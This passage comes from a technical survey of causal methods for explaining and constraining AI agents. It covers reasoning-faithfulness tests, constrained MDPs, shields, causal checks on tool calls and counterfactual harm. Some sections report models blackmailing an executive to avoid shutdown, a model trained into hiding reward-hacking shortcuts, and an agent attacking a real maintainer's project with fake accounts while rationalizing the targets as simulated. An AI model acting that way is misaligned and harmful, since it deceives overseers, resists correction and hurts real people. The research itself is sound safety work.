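In one run, the edit made the agent start from the premise that humans are not warming the climate, but its final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the written reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from knowledge already stored in the model.

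The numbers are weak support for such a broad conclusion because they come from one model and are inconsistent with each other. Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 questions but also an audit of 30 reasoning traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. A rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces, and one that rounds to 92% at least 12, so the rates in the table cannot all come from the same 30.

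The score also measures something different from faithfulness, because it counts any change in the answer, whether or not the edited step implies that change. An agent also scores lower if it notices a false premise and corrects it, which Khanzadeh reports this agent often did. Someone who found a false statement about the climate in their own notes would also cross it out, and that would not be evidence that they didn't use their notes. The mathematics questions are more informative because the agent was less likely to know the answers already, and on those questions the edit usually changed the answer.

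Editing only the first step also gives the agent the most later steps in which to recover. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) instead edits each step before the conclusion, one at a time, and reports the share that are faithful.

### Why the action may survive an edit

An edited sentence may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may then ignore it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive.

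Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into models' reasoning. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. They also had the model generate many possible next sentences at the point of insertion and chose ones with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed anyone. The generated sentences had much larger effects, and for some insertions they eliminated blackmail completely. In the text right after the insertion, the handwritten sentences had no visible effect in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the generated ones.

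A test that uses handwritten edits can make reasoning look less influential than it is, while a test that chooses among sentences generated by the model may exaggerate the influence of a particular idea. For example, a sentence generated to express doubt may also begin a different plan, in which case the doubt alone did not change the outcome.

Later steps can also repair the edit. A model may write a deleted idea again two sentences further on, and the deletion then appears to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues deal with this by deleting the idea each time it comes back. The number of deletions needed is the idea's *resilience*. They then measure its importance using only the runs from which it has disappeared:

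importance = D_KL[ p(outcome when the idea is absent) ‖ p(outcome when the sentence is present) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to four models, using 20 runs per model that had ended in blackmail and generating 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as one that the assistant's survival mattered more than ethics, stopped reappearing after about one to four deletions. Removing them changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003 on this measure. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. The written statements about self-preservation therefore did little to cause the blackmail. However, the emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt, so a motive of self-preservation could have acted without appearing in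 the reasoning. Macar and colleagues do not regard the result as definitive.

One sign of repair is that the model writes more. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text often lengthened the rest of the reasoning by more than 50%, even when the final answer remained correct. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would miss this reaction.

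An action can also stay the same after an edit because it had two sufficient reasons, as when the rover slows down while carrying glass over a wet floor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how to detect this in a model with three equations, A := X, B := X and Y := A or B. Disabling only A or only B when X is 1 leaves Y unchanged, but setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes Y from 0 to 1, which reveals A's influence. The matching test for the rover is to insert "The floor is wet" when the floor is dry and the parcel contains books, and see whether the rover slows down.

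Such redundancy is common in long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting, paraphrasing or replacing one step at a time gave similar results, and attributes this to models recovering the answer from the other steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) classifies reasoning as "decorative" when removing steps does not change the answer, but acknowledges that this would also include a model that really reasoned by several routes.

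### Text that drives the action but omits the reason

Replacing all of the reasoning leaves the model less information from which to recover its original decision. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) does this with agents that manage files. Each test pair has two versions of the same history, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked. With their own reasoning, agents built on two small models moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and 41 of 104 pairs, and they never moved the locked one. When given the locked version with the reasoning written for the unlocked version, they moved the locked file in 43 and 41 pairs. The swapped reasoning was enough to make the agents move a locked file in almost every case where they would have moved an unlocked one.

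*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment that combines the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. With 90% of the other decision's reasoning included, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs. When the prompt and reasoning favoured the same action, the figure was 98.5%.

These results are compatible with Project Ariadne's. GPT-4o could answer many of Khanzadeh's questions from memory and could keep reasoning after the edit. The file agents needed to work out a fact about their own situation, and received complete reasoning that ended in a plan. Written reasoning seems to matter most when the model needs it to reach a decision.

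Reasoning can determine an agent's action and still leave out the real reason for it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each one they picked a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of that run into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

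Editing this text would change the answer, so the text would pass the test even though it doesn't reveal the hint. Finding an omitted reason requires changing the input rather than the text, as with the yellow sign on a dry floor.

### Training that hides the reasoning

Training can also change the link between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

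Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

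In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. The result also shows a limit of editing tests, since there is no sentence to edit if a shortcut never appears in the reasoning.

### Replaying a real incident

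In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model wrote that its targets were simulated characters in the exercise.

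*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this belief explained the attack by editing the information available to the model while leaving its written reasoning alone. During long tasks, the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 different statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue in a simulator for up to 50 turns, and did this 25 times for each number of added statements they tested.

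Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even when all 16 facts contradicting its justification were added. Yet with only about four of them, it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

If the belief that the maintainer was simulated had caused the attack, removing the belief should have stopped it. The results do not show whether the edits removed it. In one of the runs with the prohibition, the model wrote about the contradictions in its summary and attacked anyway. Its answers to separate questions do not establish whether the belief was gone, because a model may assess a situation differently when asked about it than during a task.

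Other evidence suggests that the plan came before the justification. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of this a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. It gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company. It also described the maintainer as simulated more often as the task went on, without evidence for the change. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training data to check.

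The agents often gave no reason that could be tested as a cause of their actions. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

In a larger set of simulations covering 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 1%. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If these stated reasons caused the models to hold back, removing the obstacles should increase the number of attacks by Mythos 5 and make little difference to Opus 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models stopped by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier. The low rates of newer Anthropic models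 are harder to interpret because those models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

When several language-model agents work together, a failure may be caused by a step taken long before the failure became visible. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, warn that small early errors can cascade through dependent tasks. *Failure attribution* means identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail.

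*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the problem of identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains labelled failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The highest accuracy language models achieved from reading the logs was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. These figures are for models from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

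Identifying the decisive step is difficult partly because researchers define it differently. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines it as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Suppose one agent records the wrong room for a delivery at step 2, a second agent approves the order at step 5, and nobody can correct it after that. The first definition places the decisive error at step 2 and makes the first agent responsible. The second places it at step 5, because the second agent could have caught the mistake until then. A method can therefore score badly on one benchmark for an answer that would be correct on the other.

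Replay can test either answer. To test step 2, one corrects the room number and reruns every later step. AgenTracer is a small language model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Some of the labels came from the same method of correcting actions in failed runs and checking whether the task then succeeded.

One can test whether failure was already inevitable at a given step by generating many continuations from that step. If failure is inevitable at one step, it is also inevitable at every later one, so a binary search can find the first such step. In a run of 100 steps, the search checks about seven steps, which takes 140 partial reruns at 20 continuations each. But even 20 failures out of 20 cannot prove that success was impossible, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. It may be more practical to look for the step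 at which the chance of success drops most.

If two agents each made a mistake that was enough by itself to cause the failure, the search has to try combinations of corrections, as in the tests for actual causes described earlier.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates explanations as well as the steps themselves. For each step that contributed to a failure, a model generates a diagnosis of what went wrong and what the agent should have done. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 10 on criteria such as whether it agrees with human judgments and is supported by the log. A high score shows that the diagnosis is plausible to a reader, but it can still be wrong, just as an agent's plausible stated reason can. A developer could substitute the recommended action and rerun the task to see whether it succeeds.

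## Limiting what an action may cause

Even a correct explanation of why the rover drove fast does not stop it from driving fast again. An operator can also restrict an agent in advance, for example by requiring that the rover slip on at most 10% of its trips. The two standard methods are the constrained MDP, which limits an average, such as the slip rate, and the shield, which blocks individual actions.

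### Limits on average cost

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize E_π[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E_π[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d,

where r is the reward, c the cost, d the limit, and γ a discount on later steps. For the rover, let each trip be a single step. A fast trip earns 1 and a slow one 0, a slip costs 1, and d is 0.1.

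As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain, linear programming can find the best policy if the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known. Otherwise, the usual approach is to put a price λ on each unit of cost, called a multiplier, and adjust it in rounds:

1. Train the agent to maximize r − λc.
2. Measure the average cost J of the resulting policy.
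3. Change λ to λ + α(J − d), but never below 0. The step size α sets how fast the price moves.

With λ = 0, the rover always drives fast and slips on 14% of trips. If α is 5, each round then raises the penalty λ by 0.2. As before, driving fast on a wet floor is no longer worthwhile once λ exceeds 2.5. The rover then drives fast only on dry floors and slips on 6% of trips, which is below the limit, so λ falls again. The two policies then alternate, and the rover slips on 10% of trips on average. The best single policy also mixes them, driving fast on every dry floor and on half of the wet ones.

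In this example, the rover breaks the limit for the first 13 rounds. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that multiplier methods do not formally guarantee safety, either during training or for the policy they produce. On one trip in ten, even the best policy, which meets the limit exactly, takes a 50% chance of slipping. The limit applies to the average and does not cap the harm to any particular person.

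### Shields

A shield checks each action against a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_min(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and P_min(s′) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. An action is allowed if its risk is at most a threshold δ. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose, and replaces a forbidden action with a fallback such as braking. If every action is too risky, the pre-shield allows only the least risky.

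Suppose the rover has a shield with δ = 0.1 that looks one trip ahead. On a dry floor, the shield allows both speeds. On a wet floor, it blocks fast driving, which has a risk of 0.5, and allows slow driving, which has a risk of exactly 0.1. From its first training trip onward, the rover therefore drives fast only on dry floors and slips on 6% of trips.

This protection restricts fast driving to 80% of the rover's trips, whereas the average limit would permit 90%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a similar example, in which the best policy within the limit takes a risky action half the time and a conventional shield would forbid it completely. The threshold also applies to each decision separately, so ten fast trips over dry floors would all pass, although the chance of at least one slip among them is 40%.

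The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, which must contain the transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety. Pranger and Könighofer's software automates most of the other work, but the user still has to write the model for anything outside a set of simple grid worlds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remove the need to write a model by having the agent learn to estimate future costs and keep a running budget for them. Their bound on the average cost depends on how accurate these estimates are.

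### When the logs misstate the effect

Both methods are meant to limit what an action causes. Learning the effects of its actions by trial and error would make the rover slip many times, so its operator may prefer to estimate the slip rates from existing logs. But pooling the human drivers' logs without accounting for the floor gives the wrong rates for whole policies as well as for single speeds.

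| Policy | Slip rate estimated from pooled logs | True slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 6.2% | 14% |
| Fast on dry floors and half of wet ones | 6.3% | 10% |
| Fast only on dry floors | 6.4% | 6% |
| Always slow | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The estimates from the pooled logs put all four policies within the 10% limit, including "always fast". They also rank the policies in the reverse of their true order. With a 7% limit, the operator relying on these estimates would approve "always fast" and reject "always slow".

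If the logs record the floor, the back-door adjustment recovers the true rates. For a policy π, it is

P(slip | do(π)) = Σ_floor P(floor) × Σ_speed π(speed | floor) × P(slip | speed, floor).

For "fast only on dry floors" this gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. A constrained MDP or a shield that used these rates would reject "always fast".

The choice of variables to adjust for depends on the causal graph. In a sequence of decisions, the variables at each step must block every back-door path from the action to the next state, and none may be an effect of the action (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). For the rover, wheel spin would be a bad choice because fast driving causes slips partly by making the wheels spin. Comparing only trips with equal wheel spin would therefore hide part of the danger of driving fast.

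The logs must also contain enough cases of each action in each condition. A thousand logged trips would include only about 20 fast ones on wet floors, so the 14% estimate for "always fast" would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The standard error for "fast only on dry floors" would be 0.8 points, since the drivers usually drove that way. A cautious operator would apply the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval, and "fast only on dry floors" would still pass, at about 7.3%. If nobody had ever driven fast on a wet floor, the formula could not produce an estimate for "always fast".

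### When nobody recorded the confounder

Even without a record of the floor, the logs can be used to bound the probability of a slip at each speed. Fast trips that ended in a slip made up 4.6% of all trips. Slow trips made up another 26%, and any number of those, from none to all, might have ended in a slip at the fast speed. P(slip | do(fast)) therefore lies between 4.6% and 30.6%. The same reasoning gives a range of 1.9% to 75.9% for slow driving, so neither speed is certain to meet the 10% limit.

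*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends this worst-case reasoning to long sequences of decisions. Its algorithm, Causal DQN, learns from recordings of another agent. For the action the other agent took, it uses the recorded reward and next state. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. This gives a lower bound on the value of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest bound.

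The experiments tested Causal DQN on recordings of Atari games in which the learner could not see everything the demonstrator saw. In Pong, the demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. The learner could not see the opponent, so centre shots looked better than they were. Causal DQN outperformed standard DQN in all twelve games. This is good evidence that the bounds help with confounded recordings, but the experiments measured game scores and set no safety limits.

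A good worst case does not make an action safe, however. In the rover's logs, fast driving has the better worst case (30.6%, against 75.9% for slow driving) only because the drivers usually drove fast. An agent that chose the speed with the better worst case would always drive fast, and the rover would slip five times as often as at the slow speed, even though the bound is correct. An operator with a 10% limit should approve neither speed until there is better evidence.

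Bounds become narrower if one assumes that the hidden factor had only a limited influence on past decisions. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, express this influence as a number Γ. Knowing the hidden factor may change the odds of the recorded action by a factor of at most Γ, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For a policy that always drives fast, their upper bound on the slip rate is

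P(fast and slip) × [1 + Γ × (1/P(fast) − 1)].

With the rover's numbers, this is 6.2% for Γ = 1, 7.8% for Γ = 2 and 10% for Γ = 3.3. An operator who assumed Γ was at most 3 would therefore approve "always fast". The true Γ is about 26, because the odds of driving fast were 0.74 to 0.26 overall but only 1 to 9 on wet floors.

Ek and Zachariah's method learns a treatment policy from half of the data and uses the other half to check, with 90% confidence, that the share of treated patients who do not benefit stays below a limit. They simulated a hidden confounder with Γ = 2 and repeated the procedure on 1,000 datasets. The policies exceeded the limit too often when the method assumed Γ = 1. Assuming Γ = 2 kept them within the limit, but more patients did not recover.

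To choose Γ, they suggest hiding a recorded variable and measuring how much the odds change. In data from a school experiment on class sizes, the two most influential variables gave values between 1.5 and 1.7. This works only if the missing factor is no more influential than the recorded ones. If the rover's logs contained the parcel's weight and the time of day, the operator could not tell from either that drivers reacted so strongly to something else.

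Another option is to use a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. For the rover, this could be a humidity reading. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows that when a hidden context affects both actions and rewards, logs alone do not determine the rewards of actions, but suitable proxies can make those rewards identifiable. The proxies must vary enough with the hidden context to distinguish its possible values.

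### Checking an agent's tool calls

Language-model agents act on other software through tool calls, which are commands such as restarting a service or deleting old logs. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, proposes a causal check on each call before it runs. The check has four steps:

1. *State the question.* Translate the call into a causal query, E[Y | do(T = t)], where T is the variable that the call would set and Y is a measure of usefulness.
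2. *Check identifiability.* Use a causal graph supplied in advance to decide whether past data can answer the query.
3. *Estimate the effect.* If they can, estimate the benefit of the call and a lower bound that the true benefit exceeds with 95% confidence.
4. *Give a verdict.* The four possible verdicts are below.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Execute | The effect is identifiable, the lower bound reaches a set threshold, and the call's cost is within its limit |
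| Reject | The effect is identifiable, but the bound or the cost fails |
| Experiment | The effect is not identifiable, but the call is reversible and its cost is within the limit |
| Abstain | The effect is not identifiable, and the call is irreversible or too costly |

In Rovai's example, an agent wants to add an index to a database to speed it up. The logs record the numbers of reads and writes, which affect both the decision to add an index and the database's speed. After adjusting for these numbers, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The lower bound is above the threshold of 0 and the cost is acceptable, so the verdict is to execute. If the graph also contained a hidden common cause, the verdict would be to experiment or abstain. Each approval comes with a certificate that lists the graph, the assumptions, the estimate and a fingerprint of the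 data, so that an auditor can check it later.

With the payoffs used earlier, where a fast trip gains 1 unit and a slip loses 10, always driving fast appears from the pooled logs to be worth 1.1 units more per trip than always driving slowly. After adjustment for the floor, driving fast is worth 0.12 units less, so CIVeX would reject it. If the graph showed the floor as a hidden confounder, the verdict would depend on whether the operator considered a slip reversible and minor.

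Rovai proves that the probability of a call being both approved and harmful is at most 5%. The proof assumes, among other things, that the causal graph is correct, and the certificates fail if it is wrong. The 5% is a share of all proposed calls, so if CIVeX approved 30% of them, up to one in six approved calls could be harmful without violating the bound. A call is "harmful" if it lowers Y, so side effects count only if Y includes them.

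The main test used 1,890 simulated decisions about six kinds of software task. In 1,050 of them, any hidden confounder was weak. In the other 840, Rovai made it strong enough that the logs were misleading. For each method, the table gives the percentage of decisions in which it executed a harmful action and its average score, which also penalizes missed opportunities.

| Method | Harmful, weak confounding | Score, weak confounding | Harmful, strong confounding | Score, strong confounding |
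|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of effects | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to reason about the graph | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Rule that trusts the logs | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

CIVeX executed no harmful actions, but the design of the test explains much of this. When confounding was weak, trusting the logs gave a perfect score and CIVeX's caution was a disadvantage. When confounding was strong, CIVeX without experiments did no better than abstaining every time. Its whole advantage came from the "experiment" verdict, after which the simulation supplied data from an ideal randomized trial. Real trials take time and expose some users or machines to the harmful action. The language model did about as well as CIVeX under weak confounding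 but was too cautious under strong confounding. Newer models may do better.

Rovai also used real logs from the online fashion shop ZOZO, where some recommendations had been random and so revealed each item's true appeal. The task was to approve only items with above-average click rates. CIVeX approved no bad items, while half of the items approved by a rule based on the raw click rates were bad. However, both methods were right about 56.2% of items, and the reported percentages imply that 56.2% of the items were bad. CIVeX must therefore have approved nothing, just like a program that always abstains.

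A partly simulated dataset, with real data on infants and artificial outcomes, provides better evidence. CIVeX approved a harmful treatment in 0.13% of 7,470 cases, compared with 6.5% for a rule that always treated, and it approved nearly all the helpful ones. Without experiments, it had the same rate of harmful approvals and still approved most of the helpful treatments, so adjustment accounted for most of its performance. All of these results come from one paper, written by Rovai alone.

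### Experimenting within limits

An "experiment" verdict leaves open which experiments to run. If the rover could drive at any speed, for example, its operator might look for the fastest one that keeps slips below 10%, and would want to try as few dangerous speeds as possible along the way. Aglietti, Malek and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization*, address this kind of problem. Their method looks for the variables to set, and the values to set them to, that give the best average outcome while the average effects on other variables stay within limits. It assumes that the causal graph is known and works as follows:

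1. Use the graph to discard combinations of variables that cannot improve on simpler ones.
2. Model the unknown effects on the outcome and on the limited variables, starting from past observations if there are any.
3. Score each possible intervention. In the simplest version, the score is its expected improvement on the best result so far, multiplied by the probability that it stays within the limits and divided by the number of variables it sets.
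4. Carry out the intervention with the highest score, update the models and repeat.

In one simulation, the aim was to lower a blood marker for prostate cancer by choosing doses of aspirin and statins and a calorie intake, while keeping body mass index below 25. With 100 past observations, the version that made the most use of the graph stayed within the limit in every intervention it tried. With only 10, it failed to find the best treatment, and a method that ignored the graph did better. In a simulation of protein signalling in immune cells, the two most cautious versions stayed within the limits 99.13% of the time. The method that ignored the graph stayed within them 100% of the time because it could set the limited proteins directly to permitted values.

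The score weighs the risk of breaking a limit against the expected improvement, so an intervention that may be unsafe can still score highest if it is promising enough. If a single violation would be serious, the method would also need something like a shield.

A survey by Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, compares seven methods of this family with one that uses no causal information, on 13 datasets. No method was best on every dataset, and the non-causal one was competitive in several cases. The rankings changed substantially when the methods received incorrect causal information. According to Huang and colleagues, if the graph is right but an effect is not identifiable, a sound method starts with no estimate of that effect and learns it from experiments. If the graph is wrong, the method can start with a confident false estimate. With a graph that left out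 the floor, the search would start from a slip rate of 6.2% for fast driving and might try that speed first.

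## Limiting harm to individuals

An agent can keep the rate of bad outcomes within a limit and still leave some people worse off than if it had done nothing. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give a survival rate of 80%, so a limit on the death rate would treat them alike. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because the patients who die after it would have died anyway.

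Richens and colleagues' causal model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of patients are robust (they would recover without treatment), 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, even though they would have lived without treatment. The probability that a patient has both traits is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

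### Counterfactual harm and benefit

The definition of harm compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a *default action*, written ā, such as giving no treatment. If the agent took action a in context x and outcome y followed, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where U is the person's utility and the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. The benefit b has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of an action gives its expected harm, which an agent can compute before acting. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the two treatments compare as follows.

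| Treatment | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Gain over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In each row, the gain equals the benefit minus the harm. This always holds, because max(0, d) − max(0, −d) = d for any number d. Taking d as the difference that the action makes to one person's utility, and averaging over people, gives

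E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a].

A randomized trial can measure the left side, which depends only on the average result of each action. The two terms on the right depend on how the same person would fare under both actions. An agent that maximizes expected utility will accept any amount of harm in return for an equal amount of benefit.

To change this, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a *harm-penalized utility*,

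V = U − λh,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then accepts another unit of expected harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

Suppose the rover drives slowly by default, and the person waiting for the parcel gains 1 unit from a fast trip and loses 10 from a slip. If the noise is shared between speeds, 4% of fast trips on dry floors end in a slip that slow driving would have prevented. Each of these slips leaves the person 9 units worse off than slow driving would have, so the expected harm is 0.36. The other 96% of fast trips leave the person 1 unit better off, so the expected benefit is 0.96, which exceeds the harm by the 0.6 units calculated earlier. A harm-averse rover stops driving fast on dry floors when λ exceeds 0.6 / 0.36, or about 1.7.

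Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never adds the $10, however risk-averse it is. It enlarges the investment if its risk aversion is low and cancels it otherwise, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant with a harm-aversion coefficient λ above about 12 adds the $10, which cannot leave the investor worse off.

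### Who picks the default action?

Richens and colleagues measure harm relative to a default action, which has to be specified, just as a clinical trial has to specify what the control group receives. Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. The natural default is treatment 1, which would have saved this patient with probability 0.6, so the doctor's inaction was harmful. If a passer-by with no duty of care fails to treat the same patient, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by failed to benefit the patient but did no harm.

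*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects that under this definition the default action can never be harmful. Suppose medical guidelines set the default, and a doctor follows them and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. Under the definition, the prescription does no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the action a doctor should take. If the baseline is no treatment, the prescription does count as harmful.

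That reply answers the example but leaves the choice of default to whoever asks the question, and a bad choice can make a harm-averse agent more dangerous. Suppose the rover's operator sets the default to fast driving, because that is how people drove on most trips. On wet floors, slow driving then has an average benefit of 3.6 units from preventing slips and an average harm of 0.6 units from delaying trips on which the rover would not have slipped. Slow driving is still 3 units better on average, but if λ is above 5, the penalty for the delays exceeds 3 units and the rover drives fast on wet floors. An operator should therefore check how the agent's behaviour changes under other plausible defaults before raising λ.

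### Backup causes and a rival definition

Comparing outcomes also gives odd answers when a second cause would have led to the same outcome. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a man dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died either way, so by this comparison the heart attack did him no harm.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along chosen arrows of the causal graph. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill the man, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack directly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets an analyst pick the arrows that give the verdict they want.

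Richens and colleagues defend the choice with two stories that have the same causal graph. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say the thief harmed the man, but many would say the shooter did not harm the captive. Since the graphs are identical, the difference must come from something the analyst adds. Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect for the theft, but the total effect for the shooting.

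Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's utility is below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one, under Halpern's 2015 definition.

*Strict harm* also requires that the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome. In the main example, Bob is the driver of a self-driving car that injures him by swerving into a fence to avoid a stationary car. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed Bob but not strictly. If it could also have alerted him, and he would have steered around the obstacle, it harmed him strictly. Applying the definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the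 car had, but does not settle who is right.

The default utility also separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in a country where waiters rely on tips, but not in one where nobody expects them. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. Their definition, like that of Richens and colleagues, therefore depends on a judgment about what people are entitled to expect.

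Under the definition in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% under the definition of Richens and colleagues. The 16% are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). The 20% are all the patients treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 2 is more harmful under both definitions. But under the *Quantifying Harm* definition, treatment 1 is harmful only because treatment 2 exists, whereas doctors usually judge a drug's harm against a placebo.

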